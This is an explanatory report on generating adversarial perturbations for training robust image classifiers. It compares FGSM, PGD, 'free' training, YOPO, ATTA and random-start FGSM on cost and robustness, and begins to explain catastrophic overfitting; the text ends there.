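# Generating adversarial perturbations to train robust classifiers: speed against strength

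## What are adversarial perturbations, and why train on them?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier err. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the species of animal in a photograph. Modern classifiers do very well on ordinary inputs but very badly on adversarially perturbed ones. In adversarial training, one of the most effective remedies so far, an algorithm perturbs the training inputs to cause errors, and the classifier trains on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. This is slow because computing the perturbations takes up most of the training time, so much research has gone into computing them faster.

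The errors matter most where someone has a reason to cause them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives computer vision for driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples.

### How a small change causes an error

The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks. Each network takes an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue), and computes a probability for each class. The output depends on the network's weights, often millions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how wrong the output is. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

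To lower the loss, training software runs the network forwards, from image to loss, then works backwards through the same operations to find the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. One forward and one backward computation together make a pass, the unit researchers use to measure how much computation an attack takes. If the backward computation continues to the image, it also yields the input gradient, the rate at which the loss would change as each entry of the image increases. Ordinary training doesn't use the input gradient, but an attacker can use it to decide which entries to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

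Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied those instructions to a photograph of a panda. They changed every entry of the image by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction raised the loss. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a human. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

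Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. If a score inside the network is a weighted sum of the $n$ input entries, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then moving each entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of entries, even though no entry moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about $96m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If a coin toss decides whether each entry goes up or down, and all the weights have magnitude $m$, the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $1.7m$.

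Experiments also show that adversarial perturbations do more damage than random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

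Addition may be only part of the explanation. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric one. They sampled images that a standard network confidently assigns to a given class and found that these vary along roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary along about 20 at most. If each of the network's classes fills nearly the whole space, any image lies close to all of them.

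### Threat models and norms

A threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. It usually contains all changes up to a given size, called the radius $\epsilon$, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. Four norms are in common use. To see how they differ, suppose the brightness of three grey pixels goes from (100, 50, 200) to (103, 50, 196), on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The change is (3, 0, −4).

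| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count as it was, but the literature treats it as one.)

The choice of norm matters because each norm permits changes that another forbids. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 4 may change all three pixels, but only slightly. An attacker with an ℓ0 radius of 1 may change only one pixel, but can turn it from black to white.

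Software normally rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, which is why radii are written as fractions such as 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ value for small colour images. This radius lets each entry change by about 3% of its range. The radius has to stay small because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving no classifier able to identify it correctly.

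These norms only roughly measure whether two pictures look the same to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to most people but can change many entries by far more than 8/255. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ norm because earlier work had studied it as a natural notion of a small change, and they left better measures of similarity to future research.

### From early experiments to a min-max problem

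Szegedy and colleagues fixed a target class and searched for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would move an image into it. This differs from the attack task that later became standard. Computing the change exactly was too hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. They kept a pool of the resulting adversarial examples, continuously replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. They hoped this would produce a better classifier in general. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, test error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. However, the optimiser was too slow for anyone to experiment with widely.

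Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and looked for the most harmful change of that size, which they approximated using a single input gradient. This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was quick enough to generate new examples against the current network throughout training. On MNIST, training on these examples reduced the error rate on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same magnitude, which left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the improvement depended on the direction of the changes.

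Mądry and colleagues then wrote down the problem that all such training tries to solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution of input-label pairs (in practice, over the training set). $\mathcal{S}$ is the threat model, $\delta$ is one perturbation from it, and $L$ is the loss on the perturbed input $x+\delta$.

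For each input, the inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. The label $y$ stays fixed, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true class of an input, for example from cat to dog.

Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards. In theory, the formula provides a guarantee that if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ will cause an error, even one found by a new attack. The formula is still the standard statement of the problem, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) opens its account of adversarial training with it.

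### Why training relies on an attack

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. The loss has many local maxima as a function of the image, and a hill-climbing method that reaches one can't determine whether another is higher.

Checking every possibility is also infeasible. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear and easy to search, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ such patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast as the networks grow. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same group, noted that robustness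 to perturbations is one of those properties. Their solver was a large advance, but it handled networks of 300 ReLU units each, while a typical image classifier has hundreds of thousands.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be easier to verify. The verification tools also have an active community, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But proving a property of one finished network is much less work than solving the inner problem repeatedly for every training image while the network changes.

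So training uses an attack, an algorithm that follows the input gradient to find a perturbation with a high loss, though not necessarily the highest. FGSM takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and projects the result back onto the allowed set after each. The loss an attack finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, so training on a weak attack may minimize a loss that underestimates the worst case.

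Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. Somewhat reassuringly, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. As they acknowledge, a much higher isolated peak could still exist, but gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find it.

### Why the attack runs again at every step

The most harmful perturbation depends on the network's weights, which change at every training step, so older perturbations become less effective. Mądry and colleagues measured something close to this on their adversarially trained network, which classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven-step PGD perturbations computed against that network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while those computed against an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%. Perturbations prepared in advance on an ordinary network would therefore add almost nothing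 by the end of training.

Danskin's theorem also gives a formal justification for finding the perturbation first and then updating the weights as if the perturbed image were any other image. By the theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the plain loss at the perturbation that maximizes it for the current weights. The theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maxima, but ReLU networks are not smooth and approximate attacks do not find exact maxima. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

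An attack of $K$ steps needs $K$ passes for each batch of images, and the weight update needs one more, so training with a seven-step attack takes eight passes per batch, while ordinary training takes one. With 50,000 training images and 100 rounds through them, the attack runs five million times. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed training with PGD and with FGSM on the same network, data and schedule. Training took 7,027 seconds with PGD and 1,996 with FGSM.

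### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, in Salvatore and colleagues' strict sense, is the share of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Since nobody can search the whole allowed set, published figures give accuracy under a named attack. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower them. With the same weights, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Many recent papers report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

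Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues list a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. One of the more robust networks in their comparison reaches 71.07% robust accuracy, which is much higher than Mądry and colleagues' result but still far short of human vision.

Most of the experiments use one of four image collections:

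- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, among them cats, trucks and ships.
- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so only 600 images per class.
- Tiny-ImageNet: 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, with 100,000 images for training.
- ImageNet: about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly fed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 entries each.

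An algorithm computes the perturbations in this research, so they are synthetic rather than collected from real attackers. The same literature also uses "synthetic" for whole new training pictures produced by a generative model. Pan and Yao note that leading robust classifiers increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of such pictures. Generated pictures enlarge the training set, whereas perturbations alter the images already in it, and a classifier can train with both. Pan and Yao ban generated pictures from their benchmark because a gain in robustness might otherwise come from the additional data rather than the training method.

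## How are the perturbations computed, and what does each method cost?

FGSM needs less compute, while PGD produces stronger perturbations. Most of the faster methods proposed since 2019 are designed to match PGD's results using close to the same compute as FGSM.

### FGSM: one step, exact for a linear loss

Let $g$ be the input gradient at an image $x$, and $g_i$ its value for entry $i$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

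$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \approx\ L(\theta,\,x,\,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

FGSM treats this approximation as exact. Under the ℓ∞ norm each entry has its own limit, $|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i=\epsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and at $\delta_i=-\epsilon$ if $g_i$ is negative. Together, these choices give

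$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

and the predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a radius of 0.1 give the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and a predicted rise of 0.08. Entries with a gentle slope move as far as entries with a steep one, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. The attack then clips the altered image to the valid brightness range.

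For logistic regression, FGSM finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss. This classifier separates two classes by computing a weighted sum of the input entries and converting it into a probability. Its loss always rises as the sum moves towards the wrong class, so the strongest attack pushes every entry as far as allowed in that direction. This moves the sum by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w_i$ are the weights, so robust training can use this formula instead of searching for the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a radius of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

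For deep networks, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that it is guaranteed to do so if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. A weaker condition, that no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the set, also guarantees this, because the loss then keeps rising in the direction FGSM chooses for each entry.

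Researchers disagree somewhat about how close real networks come to this linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more bends in a network's output along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and concluded that the assumption of linearity is false. But bends matter only if they make the loss start to decrease. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on FGSM perturbations at a radius of 8/255. Until that training broke down, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.

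### PGD: several smaller steps

PGD on the ℓ∞ norm works as follows:

1. Start at $\delta=0$ or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x+\delta$ and move each entry of $\delta$ by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back onto the allowed set by cutting any entry above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and raising any entry below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$.
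4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)\Big).$$

An attacker can also run the whole procedure from several random starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. These extra runs are called restarts.

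An example with a single input entry shows why smaller steps help. Suppose the loss is $2\delta-3\delta^2$ and $|\delta|$ may be at most 1. The slope is $2-6\delta$, so the loss peaks at $\delta=1/3$ with a value of 1/3. At $\delta=0$ the slope is 2, so FGSM moves the full distance to $\delta=1$. The loss there is $-1$, below the starting loss of 0, so the perturbation has made the input easier to classify.

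PGD with a step of 0.25 also moves up from 0, but only to $\delta=0.25$, where the loss is 0.3125. The slope there is still positive (0.5), so the next step goes to $\delta=0.5$, where the loss is 0.25. The slope is now −1, so the attack steps back to 0.25 and keeps alternating between these two points. A step of 0.1 would get closer to the maximum, reaching $\delta=0.3$ and a loss of 0.33 after three steps.

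But smaller steps limit how far the attack can move, because $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ cover a distance of at most $K\alpha$. If the loss were $2\delta$, the maximum would be at the edge, $\delta=1$. Steps of 0.25 would reach it in four moves, and projection would then keep the attack there, but steps of 0.1 would need ten.

PGD can also stall. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) notes that an idealised version with infinitely small steps stops wherever the gradient is zero. This may be a saddle point, from which the loss still rises in some directions. Restarts reduce the risk of a bad result but multiply the computation. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), the test attack takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, or 500 passes per batch, which is practical for testing a finished network but not for every step of training.

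### Counting passes

Training with PGD-K takes $K+1$ passes per weight update, and training with FGSM takes two. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give timings that show how well this count predicts actual running time. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with four different numbers of PGD steps and tested each trained network with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

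| PGD steps in training | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.18% | 22.30% |
| 3 | 785 | 89.95% | 41.38% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.24% | 43.55% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.49% | 47.07% |

Each additional step added about 177 minutes. With ten steps, the attack took 1,813 of the 2,027 minutes, or 89%, close to the 10/11 expected from the number of passes. Using fewer PGD steps is a poor way to save time, as robust accuracy in the table falls by more than half between ten steps and one.

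FGSM training wastes some computation in its two passes. The backward pass that computes the input gradient could also compute the weight gradient with little extra computation. Goodfellow and colleagues' original training loss could use that weight gradient, because it averaged the loss on the unaltered image with the loss on the perturbed one. Methods that train only on perturbed images discard the weight gradients from the attack's passes, and PGD-7 discards seven for every one it uses.

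### "Free" training: one backward pass for two purposes

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed a method that discards none of them. For each batch (the group of images behind one weight update), the algorithm does the following:

1. Run one pass on the images with their current perturbation, and collect both the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
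3. Move the perturbation by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it to the allowed set.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all, then go to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Every pass now updates the weights, so each update takes one pass, as in ordinary training. To keep the total number of passes the same, the algorithm divides the number of epochs by $m$. Researchers often set $m$ to 8.

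This shortcut has two drawbacks. The perturbation is always slightly out of date, because the algorithm computes it with the weights from before the latest update. The network also sees the same batch several times in a row, so it might forget what it learned from earlier batches. Shafahi and colleagues tested for this by training non-robust networks with replayed batches. Clean accuracy dropped somewhat, but even at $m=16$ it stayed above the 87.25% of a network trained with PGD-7.

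On CIFAR-10, "free" training with $m=8$ replays took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.82%, slightly above PGD-7's 45.84%, while its clean accuracy of 85.96% was slightly below PGD-7's. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the number of replays, and was only 33.92% with $m=2$ for about the same training time. On CIFAR-100, the method beat PGD-7 on both robust and clean accuracy.

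It also made robust training on ImageNet feasible for smaller research groups. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet classifier in about two days on four graphics processors. The earlier efforts they cite used 53 and 128 processors, although those trained against a different kind of attack, which pushes each image towards a chosen class.

Sharing the gradient can cause problems in networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using averages over the current batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on clean and perturbed images together, found that naive sharing made training unstable. The suspected reason was that the attack used long-run averages while the training step used those of the current batch. Using the current batch for both leaked information between its images, which the network could exploit to reach unreasonably high training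 accuracy.

"Free" training is still used. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust networks this way, and Teymourian and colleagues (2026) include it among their comparison methods.

### YOPO: repeated work in the first layer only

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found a different redundancy. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so by the chain rule the input gradient is a product of two factors:

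$$\nabla_\delta L \;=\; p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta).$$

Here $f_0$ is the first layer and $p$ is the rate at which the loss changes with that layer's output. Computing $p$ requires a pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves only one layer and takes little compute.

YOPO-$m$-$n$ therefore computes $p$ with a full pass, freezes it, and updates the perturbation $n$ times using only the first layer. It does this $m$ times per batch, adds up the weight gradients from the $m$ intermediate perturbations, and applies them in a single update. By Zhang and colleagues' count, YOPO-5-3 updates the perturbation 15 times with five full passes. They derived the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory about how best to steer a system over time, but the chain rule is enough to understand the algorithm.

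YOPO saves computation but makes the gradient less accurate, because the frozen $p$ is correct for the first of the $n$ updates and becomes increasingly out of date after that. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyses the method as two nested gradient searches with inexact gradients and proves that it still converges under certain assumptions. With $n=1$, $p$ is never out of date, and YOPO is almost the same as "free" training, except that it updates the weights only at the end of the batch.

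On a large CIFAR-10 network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% robust accuracy in 476 minutes, while PGD-10 took 5.7 times as long (2,713 minutes) to reach 47.04%. Zhang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs (rounds through the training set) with YOPO and 105 with PGD. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO and 25.8 with PGD, so the faster attack accounts for a factor of about 2.2 in the speed-up and the shorter schedule for the remaining factor of 2.6. They argue that YOPO may need fewer epochs because it learns from every intermediate perturbation. That may be so, but they gave PGD 105 epochs "as a common practice" and don't report a shorter PGD run.

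YOPO's advantage over "free" training is also small. Zhang and colleagues measured 47.00% for "free" training with $m=8$, which took 667 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues then matched the network and batch size, used $m=10$, and obtained 48.03%.

### Stored perturbations from earlier epochs

Ordinary PGD computes each image's perturbation from scratch in every epoch, even though it computed one for the same image an epoch earlier. To test whether the old perturbation is still useful, Zheng and colleagues compared how much the same perturbations harmed an adversarially trained network and the versions of it saved at the three preceding epochs. They scored the similarity by error rate and by loss, with 1 meaning equal harm, and every score was above 0.93. Scores were lower between networks trained separately in the same way.

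ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples) stores each image's perturbation and uses it as the starting point in the next epoch, so the attack gets stronger over time. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as twelve steps of ordinary PGD.

Reusing stored perturbations raises two practical problems. Training software usually flips and crops each image at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA reverses the flip and crop before storing the perturbation. With this reversal, one-step ATTA reached 50.96% robust accuracy, compared with 42.55% without it and 41.64% when Zheng and colleagues removed the random changes altogether. The second problem is that the weights change rapidly early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discards all stored perturbations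 every ten epochs and begins again.

One-step ATTA took 134 minutes, against 2,027 for PGD-10, and was also more robust (50.96% against 47.07%). Using fewer attack steps again explains only part of this 15-fold speedup. ATTA with ten steps makes as many passes per update as PGD-10, but it took 690 minutes. That speedup of about 2.9 times presumably comes from ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs, along with differences in code. Going from ten steps to one contributed the remaining factor of about 5.

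ATTA also needs memory, since it stores a perturbed copy of the whole training set, which is about 190 billion numbers for ImageNet at the usual image size. Zheng and colleagues still trained an ImageNet classifier in 97 hours on one graphics processor, with almost the same robust accuracy as "free" training. Researchers have since tried to reuse perturbations with less storage. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes two methods, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK, that start a single FGSM step from a stored perturbation, and a third, FGSM-UAP, that stores a few perturbations to use on many images.

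Reused perturbations may get stuck while the network learns to resist those specific perturbations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same method to a different problem and calls it efficient "but not principled" for this reason. It carries one set of perturbations from batch to batch during training, taking three steps on each batch, but computes new ones with more steps for evaluation.

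### Learned attackers

Some researchers have tried to avoid gradient steps by training a second network, called a generator, to output the perturbation directly. For a fixed classifier, the worst perturbation depends only on the image and its label, so the generator might learn to predict it from them. One forward pass through the generator would then replace $K$ passes through the classifier.

But the classifier changes throughout training, so the generator has to keep learning too. Each generator update requires backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator, which cancels much of the reduction in computation. An ordinary gradient attack needs no such training because it computes the input gradient from the current classifier.

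The limited evidence on whether learned attackers work well isn't encouraging. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that early versions were slower than standard training and struggled on ImageNet, where a generator would have to cover a huge variety of images. However, they were promoting a rival method and ran no comparison of their own. You and Lee review roughly twenty fast methods and describe only one, FGSM-SDI (2022), as using a generator. They list it among the methods that improve an attack's starting point, so generators are now used mainly to assist a gradient step.

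### FGSM from a random start

Wong and colleagues noticed that networks trained with "free" training resist PGD, even though each of its steps is a full-size FGSM step and networks trained on plain FGSM were known not to resist PGD. They suspected that the starting point made the difference. Plain FGSM starts from the unaltered image, whereas "free" training starts each new batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. That perturbation was computed for different images, so there was little reason to think it was an especially good start, and perhaps any nonzero start would do.

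Their algorithm has four steps per batch:

1. Draw every entry of $\delta$ at random, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x+\delta$ and move each entry by $\alpha=1.25\,\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
4. Update the weights on $x+\delta$.

FGSM with a random start takes two passes, the same as plain FGSM. The random start doesn't make any single step reliable. In the earlier example, a step of 1.25 from $\delta=-0.8$ reaches 0.45, where the loss is 0.29. The same step from 0.2 overshoots to 1.45, and clipping moves it back to 1, where the loss is −1.

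Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a random start in 2017, which began halfway to a corner of the allowed set and then took a step of $\epsilon/2$. Wong and colleagues compared this with a uniform start and a full step of $\epsilon$ on MNIST over ten runs. The older version averaged 34.58% robust accuracy and varied widely between runs, while the uniform start averaged 86.21% and hardly varied.

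Their main results are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. All the runs below use the same network and techniques for faster training, and are tested with the 500-pass attack described above.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
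| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

The two scores of 0.00% come from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still appearing to resist FGSM. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation prevented this even though that perturbation was computed for other images, which supports the suspicion about "free" training.

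Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is "as effective as PGD-based training". This holds against the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 in 2017, but in Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD-7 with the new techniques is 4.6 percentage points better than the best FGSM run, though it takes nearly six times as long. Newer one-step methods have narrowed the gap, and Pan and Yao find that well-designed ones can match or surpass PGD training.

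Researchers also had reason for doubt because FGSM-trained networks had so often looked robust and turned out not to be. To address this, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver to determine their robust accuracy without relying on any attack. At a radius of 0.1, the solver confirmed robust accuracy of 96.8% for the network trained on FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained on PGD, so FGSM training did produce real robustness, at least on this easy task.

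### What the attack saved and what the schedule saved

This work drew attention because training took six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD-7. Most of the time saved came from changes other than the attack.

Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. The first is a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back, which lets a network learn in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Both techniques work with any attack. Wong and colleagues then measured how long each kind of training took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

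| Training attack | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

(An epoch of "free" training counts each replay separately, so 80 epochs are ten rounds through the data with eight replays of each batch.)

The time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes, but the total time is not, because a weaker attack can need more epochs to reach the same robustness. FGSM is about four times as fast as PGD-7 per epoch but needs 15 epochs instead of 10, so it is only 2.8 times as fast overall. "Free" training has the shortest epochs but is no faster than PGD-7 overall, largely because it benefits less from the cyclic learning rate.

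The original PGD-7 code, run on the same hardware, took 4,966 minutes for 205 epochs. Reducing that to 6.34 minutes is a speed-up of about 780 times. Running PGD for fewer epochs contributed a factor of about 20, and making each epoch faster contributed about 14. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM contributed only the remaining factor of 2.8.

The factor of 14 reflects both mixed precision and a change of network and code. Wong and colleagues don't separate these effects for CIFAR-10, but they do for ImageNet, where mixed precision reduced FGSM training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours (17%) and "free" training from 52.2 to 38.8 hours (26%). If CIFAR-10 is at all similar, most of the factor of 14 came from the different network and code.

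On ImageNet, FGSM training took less total time than "free" training because it ran for 15 epochs instead of 92 and used smaller images in the early ones. The attack itself contributed nothing to the speed-up, since FGSM needs twice as many passes per update. The two methods were almost equally robust at a radius of 2/255 (43.43% for FGSM and 43.28% for "free"), but "free" training had higher clean accuracy (64.37% against 60.90%).

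Wong and colleagues also gave "free" training the shorter schedule, with the same amount of computation as FGSM. At a radius of 4/255 its robust accuracy fell from 31.08% to 27.81%, below FGSM's 30.18%. They caution that they had tuned the schedule for FGSM and that "free" training might recover with more epochs.

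## Why does training on a one-step attack suddenly fail?

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. The best-supported explanation is that the loss function stops being close to linear around the images, so a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. Other explanations concern the length of the perturbations, their fixed size, the training data and the way the weights move. Most of these explanations are compatible.

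### What happens during the failure

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. These are accuracies on test images, so the network can't simply have memorised the perturbations of individual training images.

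In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 100 batches to examine the failure more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A repeat run with more frequent saves showed that the fall took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rises because FGSM has stopped producing harmful perturbations, so the network is in effect training on ordinary images.

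A weak multi-step attack can miss the failure too. Pan found that the failed network had 86% robust accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but almost zero against PGD-10. This is an example of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust when it isn't.

The network loses robustness on some images earlier than on others. Among 1,000 held-out images, 16% of those that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images for which the network had scored the correct class only slightly above another class. In a separately trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean the same order).

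Whether a network fails depends on the radius. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. "Free" training and training with two-step PGD also failed, but at larger radii than plain FGSM. The failure therefore seems to arise whenever the attack is too weak for the radius, even if the attack takes more than one step.

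### The loss stops being nearly linear

To measure how close a network comes to the constant input gradient that makes FGSM exact, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with every entry drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The cosine compares the directions of two gradients, one at the image and one at a random point nearby. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the gradient at the image gives no information about which way the loss rises at the other point.

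In the FGSM-trained ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that robustness collapsed. The FGSM and PGD perturbations, which had been similar, also became nearly perpendicular.

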